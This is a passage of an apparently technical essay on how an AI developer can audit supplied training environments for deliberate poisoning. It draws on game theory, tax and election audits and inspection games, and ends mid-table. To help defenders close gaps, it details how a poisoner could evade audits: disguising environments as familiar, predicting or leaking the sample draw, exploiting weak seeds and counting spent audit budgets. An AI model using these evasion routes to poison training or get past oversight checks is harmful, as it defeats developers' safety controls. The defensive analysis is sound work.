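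*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* gives a general principle for setting audit rates when people choose what to report. Somebody who falsely claims to belong to category k receives a payment but risks a penalty, so the claim is worth the payment minus the audit probability times the penalty. The paper's audit rates bring this value down to nearly the same level, u, for every category that needs audits:

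audit probability for category k = (payment for k − u) / penalty for k

Categories that offer a cheat less than u need no audits. The best plans make one false claim very slightly more attractive than the others, so the auditor knows which false claim to expect from any remaining cheats.

The plans are designed for the case where indifferent people do what is worst for the auditor, so their results hold even in the worst equilibrium. In one example, honest people receive 1 or 2, and anyone who falsely claims 2 risks a penalty of 4. A liar receives 2 − 4p on average, where p is the audit probability, which equals the honest payment of 1 when p is 25%. At exactly that rate, everyone entitled to 1 may lie, which leaves the auditor with a payoff of 0.25. At a slightly higher rate, everyone is honest and the auditor's payoff is almost 1.875.

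For a poisoner, the most tempting claim is that an environment is ordinary. Suppose the poisoner needs only one environment, and can either leave it looking novel or spend s on disguising it. As before, success gains the poisoner d and discovery costs them b. The two options are equally attractive when

audit rate for high scores − audit rate for low scores = s / (d + b)

If the gap is any larger, the poisoner will use the disguise, and the extra audits of high-scoring environments are wasted. If disguise is free, the score should have no effect on the audit rate. If it costs a tenth of d + b, a developer with 100 audits, 200 high-scoring environments and 1,800 others should audit 14% of the first group and 4% of the second. (This is an illustration, and it assumes that every environment could do the same harm.)

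Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, similarly treat audits as a way to raise the expected cost of faking. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their behaviour to get a better result. If a feature is useful but easy to fake, most earlier models can only give it less weight or drop it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also let the institution check individual features. In their example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, inflate their income for 0.3 or invent assets for 0.2, and getting caught costs 2. If the institution checks each claim 5% of the time, inventing assets has an expected cost of 0.3 and is the cheapest option. If it checks 40% of the time, that cost rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. The institution can then keep using the information about assets.

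Novelty scores are harder to protect in this way. An auditor can show that an applicant's claimed assets don't exist, but when a poisoner writes an environment to resemble familiar ones, the resemblance is real. The developer can still check specific claims, such as a supplier's statement that an environment is a minor revision of an old one.

A score that combines several features may give the poisoner several ways to avoid suspicion, and blocking one achieves little while the others remain open. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best audit plan in this case is NP-hard with a fixed limit on inspections, so a fast method for large numbers of features is unlikely to exist. With only a few features, a computer can find the best plan exactly.

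*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* proves that, under its assumptions, an auditor gains no advantage by looking at all the reports before setting audit rates. People respond only to the audit probabilities they end up facing, so some fixed set of rates can produce any behaviour that an adaptive plan can. The proof requires that penalties rise no faster, proportionally, than payments and that no single person can affect the overall pattern of reports. A supplier with several hundred of the 2,000 environments could easily affect that pattern, so it is still open whether a developer would benefit from looking at the whole batch of scores before setting its audit rates.

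### A random floor for the three suppliers

In the three-supplier illustration, suppose the new supplier's 200 environments have the highest novelty scores. The poisoner again needs 50 units of harm, which takes 25 environments from established suppliers or ten from the new one. If the developer uses all 100 audits on the 200 highest-scoring environments, it never audits an established supplier and so never catches a poisoner there.

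The simplest fix is a random floor, which gives every environment a minimum chance of being audited, whatever its score. The developer could keep 60 audits for the 200 high-scoring environments and spread the other 40 at random over the remaining 1,800. Those 40 audits would have about a 43% chance of catching a poisoner with 25 environments in the lower-scoring group.

A poisoner at the new supplier could still make ten of its environments look familiar, which would move them below the line and leave only a 20% chance of detection. To prevent this, the developer can divide the 40 audits by supplier instead of by score. Under the exponential rule, about 11 would go to in-house environments, 18 to established suppliers and 11 to the new supplier.

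| Plan (illustration) | Detects 25 poisoned, established suppliers | Detects 10 poisoned, new supplier, high scores | Detects 10 poisoned, new supplier, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 audits on the highest scores | 0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 60 on the highest scores, 40 at random over the rest | 43% | 97% | 20% |
| 60 on the highest scores, 40 by supplier | 44% | 99% | 44% |
| 100 by supplier | 76% | 76% | 76% |

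Ignoring the score gives the developer the best worst-case chance of catching the poisoner. The 60 score-based audits improve its overall chance only if the poison is more than about 60% likely to be in a high-scoring environment. That might be true of careless attackers, but it is a strong assumption about an intelligence service. A developer that wants those audits mainly to find accidental bugs should pay for them from its quality-control budget and keep the 100 audits for finding poison.

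### What random audits teach the developer

A developer that audits only high-scoring environments never finds out which problems it missed in the others. If it retrains the score on its audit results, the new score has the same blind spot. Statisticians call this selection bias, and random audits are the usual remedy.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the IRS handles the problem. Each year the IRS picks about 15,000 tax returns at random within groups and checks them almost line by line. The results help estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and the IRS also uses them to train a risk score for choosing its other audits. It does not train the score on the results of those other audits.

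Henderson and colleagues used data from the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different methods of choosing 600 tax returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000. Each method also had to estimate the average underpayment in the whole pool.

| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that changed little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
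| Random choice | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| The same, with 10% chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Weighted random choice | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

Choosing a tenth of the returns at random removed more than half the bias and gave up about 5% of the money. Henderson and colleagues' weighted method sorts returns into bins by predicted underpayment and draws more often from the higher bins. Every return has a known chance of selection, so dividing each result by that chance gives an unbiased but less precise estimate.

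A developer can do the same calculation. Suppose it finds six faulty environments in 60 audits of the 200 with the highest scores, and one in 40 random audits of the other 1,800. The raw fault rate across the 100 audits is 7%. But each audited environment in the high-scoring group represents about 3.3 environments and each one in the random sample represents 45, so the estimate is 65 faulty environments out of 2,000, or about 3%. The estimate would have been 1% without the single fault in the random sample, so a developer needs several rounds of random audits before it can trust such a figure.

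The taxpayers in the replay had filed their returns years earlier and could not respond to the new selection methods, so the experiment doesn't show how those methods would affect cheating. TIGTA also found that the IRS trained its newer models on current returns without using past audit results, and had no process for showing that the models did better than the methods they replaced. The IRS agreed to use past audit results and to set up a measurement plan, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance.

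Random audits will give a score more training data on honest bugs than on poison. If 25 of the 1,800 lower-scoring environments are poisoned, 40 random audits per round will include a poisoned one about once every two rounds on average. An auditor who misses the poison will record that environment as clean, and training on that record will lower the scores of similar attacks. Graetz and colleagues describe the same weakness in an earlier IRS programme of random audits, which underestimated evasion when taxpayers hid cash income from the auditor.

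A poisoner might also manipulate the score's training by first sending strange but harmless environments that pass their audits, then sending strange and harmful ones. Training the score only on random audits, as the IRS does, would limit this, because the poisoner's environments would then make up only a small part of the training data.

### Whether novelty deserves extra weight

Auditors have good reason to look harder at unfamiliar environments, because they have no earlier version for comparison and may be worse at recognising poison in them. If they are worse at recognising it, the exponential rule already sets a higher audit rate, whatever the novelty score. Novelty is a much weaker guide to how much harm an environment could do, because somebody at an established supplier could copy an environment that the developer has already approved and change a few lines of its scoring code.

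An environment copied from an approved one is easy to check, because a program can list every line that differs. For environments that share code with old ones, a developer could audit only the changes and use the time saved to audit the others. A poisoner could avoid this check by writing new code that resembles the old, but that takes more work, and the developer can justify giving the score more weight when the disguise is harder to make.

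Extra audits of novel environments fall heavily on honest new suppliers. With 60 audits of the highest-scoring environments and 40 random audits of the rest, the developer audits 30% of the new supplier's environments and about 2% of everyone else's. If each audit has a 1% chance of producing a false accusation, as in the earlier example, the new supplier has a 45% chance of facing at least one false accusation. The established suppliers together have a 16% chance, although they made four times as many environments. Dividing all 100 audits by supplier would reduce the new supplier's chance to 24%. Henderson and colleagues cite research suggesting that taxpayers can also become less compliant after audits that find nothing.

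In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, the best audit rate is just high enough to make faking unprofitable. A higher rate only adds false accusations, and eventually honest applicants stop applying. In their simulation, an institution that wasn't harmed by false accusations audited more than was best for everyone. A developer might do the same if its suppliers suffer most from delays and disputes. This limit on the audit rate doesn't hold for a poisoner with nothing to lose, because no audit rate deters them.

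Honest suppliers may also make their environments look like old ones to avoid extra audits. The developer would then get less varied training material, and the score would become less informative because most environments would look familiar. The developer could reduce this incentive by paying for the extra audits itself and not delaying suppliers' payments during them.

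## Drawing the sample so that nobody can foresee it

The detection probabilities calculated so far hold for a poisoner who knows the sampling rule but not the draw, which is the list of environments that the rule selects in one round. In our example, each of 2,000 environments has a 5% chance of an audit. A poisoner who knows only this and needs ten environments has a 40% chance of being detected, but one who also knows which 1,900 environments the auditors will skip can use ten of those with no chance of detection. The developer can therefore safely publish the rule only if it keeps the draw unpredictable.

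### Equal audit rates are not enough

An easy way to pick one item in twenty from a list, called systematic sampling, is to choose a random starting point among the first twenty and take every 20th item from there. This gives every environment a 5% chance of an audit, but it can produce only 20 different samples. If a poisoner alters ten environments spaced 20 places apart, all ten fall in the same sample, so auditors find either all of them or none. The detection probability falls from 40% to 5%. A supplier whose 200 environments are listed consecutively in the developer's catalogue has just enough of them to do this.

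The table compares four ways of drawing 100 environments. All four give each environment a 5% chance.

| How the developer draws 100 of 2,000 (illustration) | Ten poisoned, hardest placement to find | Ten poisoned, easiest placement to find |
|---|---|---|
| Every 20th from a random start | 5% | 50% |
| One whole batch of 100, out of 20 batches | 5% | 50% |
| One at random from each run of 20 | 40.1% | 50% |
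| Any 100, with all lists equally likely | 40.2% | 40.2% |

If each environment has an audit probability p and the poisoner alters r of them, the detection probability can range from p, when the audit always selects all of the poisoned environments or none, to r × p (or 100%, if that is lower), when it never selects two at once. Because the poisoner chooses which environments to alter, the developer should expect the lower end of the range its sampling method allows.

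No way of drawing 100 environments can guarantee a detection probability above 40.2%. Any 100 environments include at least one member of 40.2% of the possible sets of ten. Every method therefore averages 40.2% over all placements of the poisoned environments, and a method that does better against some placements must do worse against others. A developer that wants its audits spread evenly through the catalogue can still pick one environment at random from each consecutive group of 20, which barely lowers the worst-case detection probability.

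Systematic sampling also has a version for unequal audit rates, which researchers on security games call comb sampling. The developer lays the environments end to end along a line, giving each a length equal to its audit probability, so the line's total length equals the number of audits. The developer then picks a random point in the first unit of the line, marks every point a whole number of units after it, and audits the environments under the marks. This gives every environment the right audit probability. But *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) points out that the method produces at most one more list than there are targets. For 100 audits among 2,000 environments, that is at most 2,001 lists out of roughly 10^171 possible ones.

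### What a partial leak gives away

A draw with few possible lists also makes it easier for a poisoner who learns part of the list to infer the rest. Under systematic sampling, a supplier that learns of one audited environment can work out the other 99. If every list of 100 is equally likely, the same discovery lowers the audit probability of each other environment only from 5% to 4.95%.

Xu and colleagues show how much a leak can matter in a game with four targets and two guards. When either of the first two targets is attacked, the defender loses 2 points if the target is unguarded and gains 1 if it is guarded. For the other two targets, the defender loses 1 point or gains 2. Without leaks, the defender does best by guarding each of the first two targets two-thirds of the time and each of the others one-third of the time, which gives an average score of 0. In the leak case, the attacker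 learns each day whether the first target is guarded.

| How the defender assigns the guards | Result without a leak | Result if the attacker can see target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 2 together on two-thirds of days, 3 and 4 on the rest | 0 | −1.33 |
| A mixture of all six pairs, with the same rates for each target | 0 | −0.89 |
| Target 1 always, plus one of the others at random | −0.33 | −0.33 |

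The first two plans guard each target equally often, but the first loses 50% more than the second when there is a leak. The third plan is the best possible if the defender knows that target 1 is visible. It always guards that target, so the attacker learns nothing by watching it. Its guarding rates differ from those of the other two plans, and it does a third of a point worse on days without a leak. Similarly, when a supplier hosts environments on its own servers and can see who opens them, a developer could examine all of those environments every round. The supplier would then learn nothing new from the access logs.

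Usually the defender doesn't know what will leak. Xu and colleagues then suggest choosing the most random draw that has the desired audit rates. If P(S) is the probability of drawing the list S, this means choosing the probabilities that maximise the Shannon entropy:

entropy = −sum over all lists S of P(S) × ln P(S)

When every environment has the same rate and the number of audits is fixed, the auditor can keep the sample unpredictable by making all possible lists equally likely. If the number of audits may vary, the auditor can decide on each environment independently, as in the basic version of the exponential rule. With unequal rates and a fixed number of audits, each environment i gets a weight α_i, and the probability of a list is proportional to the product of its members' weights. Xu and colleagues give a fast method for finding the weights and drawing a list. They also test a simpler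 repair to comb sampling, shuffling the targets into a new random order before each use.

In simulated games with 20 targets and ten guards, the defender's loss from a leak was only about half as large under the best possible plan as under ordinary comb sampling. The maximum-entropy draw and the shuffled comb both performed nearly as well as the best plan when any target might leak. Drawing a fixed number of environments at random from each supplier should work nearly as well for a developer, and is easier to explain to suppliers.

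Any draw with a fixed budget leaves some correlation between targets. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2017) proves that an attacker who sees whether an uncertain target is guarded always learns something about the others, because a guard in one place cannot be in another. In one example, two rangers patrol a park using three fixed schedules. A poacher who looks at a single area in the morning can always identify an area that will be unguarded in the afternoon.

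The remedy is again to use far more schedules. For simulated US air marshal assignments with 100 flights, the standard planning method used an average of 53 schedules, while the maximum-entropy method produced 99,997 different ones in 100,000 draws. In a patrol game with nine areas, a defender using maximum entropy lost little even when the attacker could see six of the areas at the start. Xu and colleagues also tried plans designed for one particular leak, which did better than maximum entropy when the defender had identified the leak correctly, but worse when the defender had misjudged it or the attacker had spread false information about it.

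Maximum entropy only limits what a poisoner can infer about environments whose audit status has not leaked. In the illustration, 95% of environments go unaudited, so a poisoner who can look up the status of 11 will find at least ten unaudited ones about 90% of the time. The developer therefore has to make sure that nobody can alter an environment once the sample has been drawn.

### A procedure for the draw

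Election auditors have a similar problem, because somebody who knew which ballots they would check could tamper with the others. In Colorado, counties first hand in their lists of ballots. State officials then roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to produce a 20-digit number called a seed, and a published program uses the seed to choose which ballots to examine. Anyone with the seed and the ballot lists can repeat the calculation.

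A developer can adapt this as follows:

1. Freeze the delivered environments. The developer stores its own copy of each one and calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It fixes the order of the catalogue, the audit rates and the drawing program, and deposits a hash of the whole record with an outside party.
2. Generate the seed afterwards, from a source that neither the developer nor any supplier controls.
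3. Run the drawing program. It can combine the seed with each environment's catalogue number, hash the result, and select the environments with the lowest values in each group.
4. Audit the frozen copies on the developer's own machines, without letting suppliers see which ones the auditors open.
5. When the audits are over, disclose enough for an outsider to repeat the draw and confirm that the auditors examined the environments on the list.

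The most important requirement is that the catalogue is final before the seed exists. Otherwise, anyone who knows the seed can run the program and put the poison in environments that the auditors will skip. The freeze must also cover everything that affects training. An environment that downloads its tasks or scoring code from the supplier when it runs is not frozen, even if its hash still matches. The developer should check the hashes again when training starts, and treat any later correction as a new environment with its own chance of being audited.

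Dice work well for a small meeting because everybody present can see that the result came about by chance, and nobody has to trust a computer. But people who were absent have to rely on witnesses or a video, and rolling dice for every delivery soon becomes tedious. A public randomness beacon is more convenient. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one that publishes a new random number every minute, so a developer can announce in advance that it will use the number from noon on a certain day. Outsiders can check that number later, but they have to trust whoever runs the beacon. Combining the outputs of several independent beacons reduces the need to trust any one operator, as long as the developer chooses the beacons beforehand.

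Voters should be able to check the draw for an election audit at once, but a developer auditing training environments has reasons to wait before revealing it. A supplier that sees the list can prepare explanations for particular environments or put pressure on the auditors. If the seed were purely public, suppliers could calculate the list themselves, since the drawing program is no secret. To prevent this, the developer can choose a long random number of its own before the public seed exists and deposit the number's hash with the outside party. The program then uses the two numbers together. Suppliers can't calculate the draw without the developer's number, and the developer can't change that number after seeing the public one, because the hash would no longer match.

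The deposit also guards against an insider at the developer who repeats the draw until they like the result. As an illustration, suppose there are ten poisoned environments and any one draw misses all of them about 60% of the time. An insider who can secretly choose the best of three draws cuts the chance of detection from 40% to 6.5%, or to 1% with five draws. For the same reason, a developer that refuses to reveal its number afterwards, or says it has lost it, should have to repeat the whole round under supervision.

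For the last step, an outside evaluator can repeat the calculation and publicly confirm that the draw was not rigged, without publishing the list. Keeping the list private limits what suppliers learn about the auditors' work from one delivery to the next.

### How draws leak in practice

A supplier can work out a seed that is too short or has been used before. Many programs accept seeds with only about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. Each audited environment the supplier knows of rules out about 19 in 20 of the remaining seeds. In the running illustration, a supplier who knew roughly eight of the 100 audited environments could usually identify the seed and, with it, the other 92. Twenty rolls of a ten-sided die give 10^20 possible seeds, which makes the search impractical. Reusing a seed is worse, because the old list and the published program may be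 enough to predict the new list.

If the selection depends only on file names, a supplier who knows the rule can predict which environments will be selected. Suppose a program hashes each file name and selects the environment if the result falls in the lowest 5% of possible values. The choices look random, but the supplier picks the names and can run the same program before delivery, then rename any poisoned environment that would be selected. The selection must therefore also depend on a seed containing something that did not exist when the supplier chose the names.

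Access requests are harder to hide. An auditor may need a password, a licence or an answer to a technical question, and the supplier will notice which environments these concern. Asking about extra environments as a disguise only partly hides the sample. If the developer asks about 400 environments and audits 100 of them, the supplier still knows that the other 1,600 will not be audited. The developer can instead ask for the same material on every environment at delivery, or hold its questions until the audits are finished.

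Even when the draw is perfectly random, an auditor who can't get a selected environment to run may be tempted to replace it with the next one on the list. A poisoner who knows this will choose environments that are slow, badly documented or prone to crashing, whose real audit rate may be close to zero. The developer can remove the temptation by refusing to train on any selected environment that its auditors can't examine. Kim and colleagues warn that small leaks or regularities can be enough for an attacker to exploit a deterministic pattern, and they list designing random audits that attackers can partly observe as one of the main challenges.

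Keeping the choice of test secret may help less than keeping the draw secret. Dey and Islam (2026) found in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* that when an attacker had chosen false training labels to evade one statistical test, switching to another did not visibly help the defender.

### A benchmark with public and private schedules

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates the difference between knowing an audit's sampling rule and knowing which items it will draw. The simulations model the regulation of online platforms. A company reports a figure between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds, which represent six years of half-yearly reports. An auditor compares the reported figure with the true value in some of the rounds and raises an alarm if the gap is too large to be a sampling error. The benchmark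 pairs five ways of cheating with five audit policies and repeats each simulation with 30 random seeds.

One of the cheats knows the audit dates, reports honestly in those rounds, and overstates the figure by 0.05 in all the others. None of the five policies caught it, including one whose four audit dates were drawn at random and then disclosed. A policy that switches to auditing every round after a suspicious gap also failed, because the cheat's honest reports on the scheduled dates never triggered the switch.

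Burnat and Davidson then kept the rule public but hid the four dates.

| What the cheat does | Share of runs in which the auditor caught it | Average number of rounds before the first detection |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the dates and is honest on them | 0% | None in 12 rounds |
| Doesn't know the dates and overstates every time | 100% | 1.3 |
| Guesses four dates and is honest on those | 100% | 2.1 |

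Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the contrast. A cheat that guesses four dates out of 12 escapes only if all four guesses are right, a 1 in 495 chance. Both uninformed cheats are also reckless, since they lie in at least eight rounds. One that lied only once would face a 33% chance of detection, and one that lied twice would face 58%. A poisoner who needs to poison only a few environments is more like these cautious cheats, so a private draw makes detection possible but not certain.

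All the results are synthetic. Burnat and Davidson give the company no payoffs and do not calculate its best response, so they can't say what a rational cheat would do about a hidden schedule. They also found a weakness that keeping the draw secret would not fix. One cheat reduced the evidence behind its reports from 1,000 cases to 100, which widened the auditor's margin of error from about 0.03 to 0.10 and hid the same overstatement of 0.05. The policies that relied on that margin missed the overstatement even when they audited the right rounds. Requiring a minimum sample size exposed it at the first audit. A supplier of training environments could similarly deliver too little code or documentation for an auditor to judge them, so the developer should set a minimum for that too.

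### The case for predictable inspections

There are serious economic arguments for telling people where or when an inspection will happen. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) considers whether police should reveal which roads they are watching. Secrecy makes drivers obey the law everywhere if police are plentiful or the fine is high compared with the gain from speeding. But when police are scarce, secrecy may deter nobody, while announcing the locations at least slows drivers down on those roads. The published version, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006), concludes that incentives need to be concentrated on people who find it hard to follow the rules.

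Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, argue for concentrating checks on an announced group, much as Lando and Shavell did for tax audits. In their example, half of all citizens will commit a crime unless they are certain the police will catch them, and the police can check only half the population. Announcing checks on everybody with brown eyes, instead of checking people at random, cuts the crime rate from one half to one quarter.

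Eeckhout and colleagues studied speed checks in the Belgian province of East Flanders, where police published the place and approximate time of some radar checks in advance. Their data cover 6.5 million cars from 2000 to 2003. They argue that announced crackdowns can be the best policy even when drivers understand the odds perfectly, and that police can compare announced with unannounced checks to measure how much the checks deter speeding.

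The argument depends on two conditions that fail when a poisoner chooses among environments. First, as Lando and Shavell noted, offenders must be unable to move from the group under inspection to the other one. A poisoner who reads an announced list of 100 environments picks ten of the other 1,900. Second, partial success must be worth having. Halving the number of speeding drivers saves lives, but protecting half of the environments is of little use if a poisoner needs only ten from the other half.

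The conditions can hold between suppliers. Suppose 20 suppliers have delivered 100 environments each, and an employee at each one is considering poisoning ten of them. Each employee would lose as much from exposure as they would gain from success, so a detection probability above 50% deters them. With 100 audits, the developer can examine five environments from every supplier, which gives a detection probability of 42% and deters nobody. If it announces instead that it will examine seven environments from each of 14 suppliers, the probability at those suppliers rises to 53%, and their employees stay honest. Six suppliers remain unprotected, but six potential attacks are better than 20. (These figures are an illustration.)

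Even here, the developer announces only the suppliers and the number of audits. It draws the seven environments secretly, because an employee who knew them would poison ten of the other 93. The plan does nothing against an intelligence service that can choose its supplier. At any of the six unprotected suppliers, the service would face no risk of detection, compared with 42% if the developer had audited every supplier equally.

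Predictable dates are easier to justify than predictable targets. Inspections at known intervals can deter cheating as well as random ones if each inspection reveals everything done since the last. They may even cost less when cheating prolongs a project, because a cheat is then more likely to still be there when the inspector arrives. But known dates work only if cheats cannot clean up before a visit or do most of their damage right after one.

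People can often foresee unannounced inspections. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, studied US nursing homes, where inspections are usually unannounced but come at fairly regular intervals. The homes relaxed after an inspection and made more effort as the next one approached, and patients' survival followed the same pattern. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field experiment with fish vendors in which hiding fish was about 3.5 times as common under frequent checks on a predictable schedule as under any other arrangement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses outside reviews of AI developers, lists random unannounced checks as one option and notes that a predictable schedule may give a developer time to select documents or influence its staff.

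A frozen training environment is different because nobody can remove poison from it before the audit, so a supplier gains nothing from knowing the date. A developer can therefore announce that it will audit every delivery in the week after it arrives, and schedule its auditors in advance, as long as it finishes before training begins.

This doesn't apply to an environment that runs on the supplier's own servers. The supplier can change it at any time, so auditors would have to use it at unpredictable times through accounts that look like ordinary training runs. Even then, they would see only what the server sent them that day, and the model might train on something else. A developer that can't obtain a copy to freeze should count the environment as not covered by its audits.

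## Auditing a stream of deliveries

Suppliers usually deliver training environments in batches over many months. A secret draw protects each batch while the auditors work on it, but suppliers often learn later which environments were examined, for example when the developer sends one back for repair.

A supplier who learns about past audits can count them. If the developer has paid for a fixed number of audits this year and the supplier knows they have all been done, the supplier can poison everything it delivers for the rest of the year without risking an audit.

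### An opponent who counts

Dresher (1962) analysed this problem for the RAND Corporation in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. An inspector may examine a fixed number of items or events in a longer series, such as weapons coming off an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. The other side sees each inspection and may violate the agreement at most once. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, call this the earliest known inspection game over time.

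Suppose a supplier delivers one environment at a time. A poisoner there scores 1 for getting poison through, −b if an audit finds it, and 0 for staying honest. Let W(n, m) be the poisoner's expected score when n deliveries are still to come and the developer has m audits left. Each delivery has four possible outcomes:

| | Clean delivery | Poisoned delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Developer audits | W(n − 1, m − 1) | −b |
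| Developer does not audit | W(n − 1, m) | 1 |

After a clean delivery, the same game continues with one delivery fewer and perhaps one audit fewer. The developer chooses the audit probability p that makes the poisoner indifferent between the two columns:

W(n, m) = p × W(n − 1, m − 1) + (1 − p) × W(n − 1, m) = (1 − p) − p × b

With no audits left, the poisoner is certain to succeed, so W(n, 0) = 1. With an audit for every remaining delivery, the poisoner stays honest, so W(n, n) = 0. Working backwards from these two values gives all the others.

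In *Recursive Inspection Games*, Bernhard von Stengel solves a more general version of this recursion. For a single violation, his solution is:

s(n, m) = C(n, 0) × b^m + C(n, 1) × b^(m − 1) + … + C(n, m)

poisoner's expected score = C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m)

audit probability = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m)

When b is 1, s(n, m) is the number of ways to choose at most m deliveries out of n. The poisoner's expected score is then the number of ways to place all m audits on deliveries other than one particular delivery, divided by s(n, m).

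With four deliveries, one audit and b = 1, s(4, 1) is 1 + 4 = 5 and C(3, 1) is 3, so the poisoner expects 3/5, or 0.6. The developer's plan looks like this for as long as the audit is unspent:

| Deliveries left (illustration) | Audit probability | Poisoner's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

In equilibrium, the poisoner attacks with the same probabilities of 1/5, 1/4 and 1/3 while the audit is unused, and always attacks afterwards. The poisoner succeeds 72% of the time, fails 12% of the time and never attacks in the remaining 16%. Von Stengel shows that if the developer commits to these audit probabilities in advance, the poisoner stays honest while any audits remain and attacks when they run out. In this example, the poisoner still attacks 60% of the time.

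### What the poisoner gains by counting

If the supplier can't see the audits, the developer can audit one of the four deliveries, chosen at random. An attack on any delivery then succeeds with probability 3/4 and fails with probability 1/4, so the poisoner expects 0.5. The poisoner also expects 0.5 if the developer audits each delivery independently with probability 1/4. This holds even if the supplier sees the audits, because earlier audits don't change the chance that the next delivery is audited.

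| How the developer audits one delivery in four (illustration) | Supplier sees past audits | Poisoner's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one, all equally likely | No | 0.5 |
| Exactly one, all equally likely | Yes | 0.75 |
| Exactly one, with von Stengel's probabilities | Yes | 0.6 |
| Each one independently | Yes | 0.5 |

In the second row, the poisoner waits for the audit and poisons the next delivery. If none of the first three deliveries is audited, the poisoner knows that the fourth will be, and sends a clean environment. This plan succeeds three times in four, and the poisoner is never caught. Von Stengel's probabilities make waiting less attractive because the last delivery has a 2/5 chance of being audited, compared with 1/5 for each of the others.

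A visible, fixed audit budget therefore helps the poisoner in two ways. Once the developer has used it up, later deliveries are safe to poison. If the developer still has an audit left for the last delivery, the poisoner knows this and can stay honest, so the audit catches nobody. The second advantage depends on the poisoner being free not to poison at all. In a related game where the violator has to act exactly once, Avenhaus and Krieger found that a fixed number of inspections works as well as a random number with the same average.

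Waiting for the last inspection is not an equilibrium strategy for a violator, so Avenhaus and Krieger reject as faulty some inspectors' worry that violators could do this. An auditor who knew that the poisoner would always wait could save the audit for the last delivery. But the worry is justified if the developer spreads a visible budget evenly, as the 0.75 in the table shows.

A visible budget also makes deterrence harder. When the poisoner would lose as much from exposure as they would gain from success, an audit probability above 50% should deter them. In another illustration, with twelve deliveries, auditing each one independently with a probability of 7/12 is enough. If the developer instead makes exactly seven audits and the poisoner can count them, the formula gives the poisoner an expected score of 0.10, so attacking is still worthwhile. Avenhaus and Krieger note that the inspector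 in Dresher's game has no strategy that deters the violator completely.

### A fixed number of audits or an average

Independent draws make the audit workload vary. With four deliveries and a 1/4 chance of auditing each, the developer audits none 32% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. Krieger and Avenhaus (2018), in *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, compare two inspection games that differ only in whether the number of inspections is fixed or an average. They note that working to an average may take more effort, but that a fixed number has no deterrent effect.

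The developer can reduce the variation without helping the poisoner. In the four-delivery illustration, it could secretly draw the number of audits (zero with probability 1/6, one with probability 2/3, two with probability 1/6) and then choose which deliveries to audit at random. Even if the supplier has seen no audits in the first three deliveries, the chance of an audit on the fourth is only 1/2. The poisoner then has no reason to prefer staying honest, so the developer never wastes an audit on a delivery certain to be clean. The poisoner's expected score stays at 0.5.

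Larger deliveries make this easier. Suppose the 2,000 environments in the running illustration arrive in 20 deliveries of 100, and the developer draws exactly five from each. The developer's workload is constant, and a supplier who knows every past audit still faces five new random audits in the next delivery. Ten poisoned environments have a 42% chance of detection if they arrive together and 40% if they arrive in ten separate deliveries. If the developer had instead used all 100 audits on the first ten deliveries, it could not have caught poison in the last ten.

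Deciding on inspections one step at a time can also be hard to organise. Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, left such plans out of a study for the European Commission because inspection authorities would have considerable trouble carrying them out. A developer using von Stengel's probabilities can avoid this by drawing the whole schedule at random beforehand. The probabilities depend only on how many deliveries and audits are left, so the supplier cannot change them before an audit first finds a poisoned delivery.

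### Poison that builds up

A poisoner may need to get several deliveries through. Von Stengel allows for this by letting the violator act repeatedly, with a different reward for each success. His example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, where the most valuable theft may be the one that completes a bomb. The game ends at the first detection, but the violator keeps the rewards from earlier successes.

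If the first success is worth r₁, the second r₂ and so on, the violator's expected score becomes

(r₁ × C(n − 1, m) + r₂ × C(n − 2, m) + …) / s(n, m)

The rewards appear only in the top line. The audit probability is the same as before, so the inspector can play the best strategy without knowing how many violations it has missed. This is useful in practice because an inspector who skips a delivery normally never learns whether it was clean.

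Part of the explanation is that the inspector's choice matters only if another violation is still to come, so the inspector can assume that one is. The rest is that von Stengel assumes a violator who is caught loses an amount proportional to the reward they were trying to win, so doubling the reward also doubles the penalty and leaves the balance between them unchanged. He proves that the result needs this assumption, but has found no simpler explanation of the full result than the algebra.

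The assumption is doubtful for poisoning. An employee probably loses the same job and faces the same prosecution whether an audit finds the first poisoned environment or the one that completes the attack. The best audit rate then depends on how far the attack has progressed. For example, with two deliveries and one audit left, the developer should audit the next delivery with probability 25% if the poisoner's gain from success there is half the loss from exposure. If the gain is twice the loss, the probability should be 40%. A developer that can't tell how much poison it has already accepted should consider several possible amounts and check how each audit plan performs in the worst case.

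The kind of damage also affects the choice between fixed and independent audits. In this table, the developer again audits one in four deliveries on average, the supplier sees every audit, and the poisoner always loses 1 point if exposed.

| What the poisoner gains (illustration) | Exactly one audit, best plan | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|
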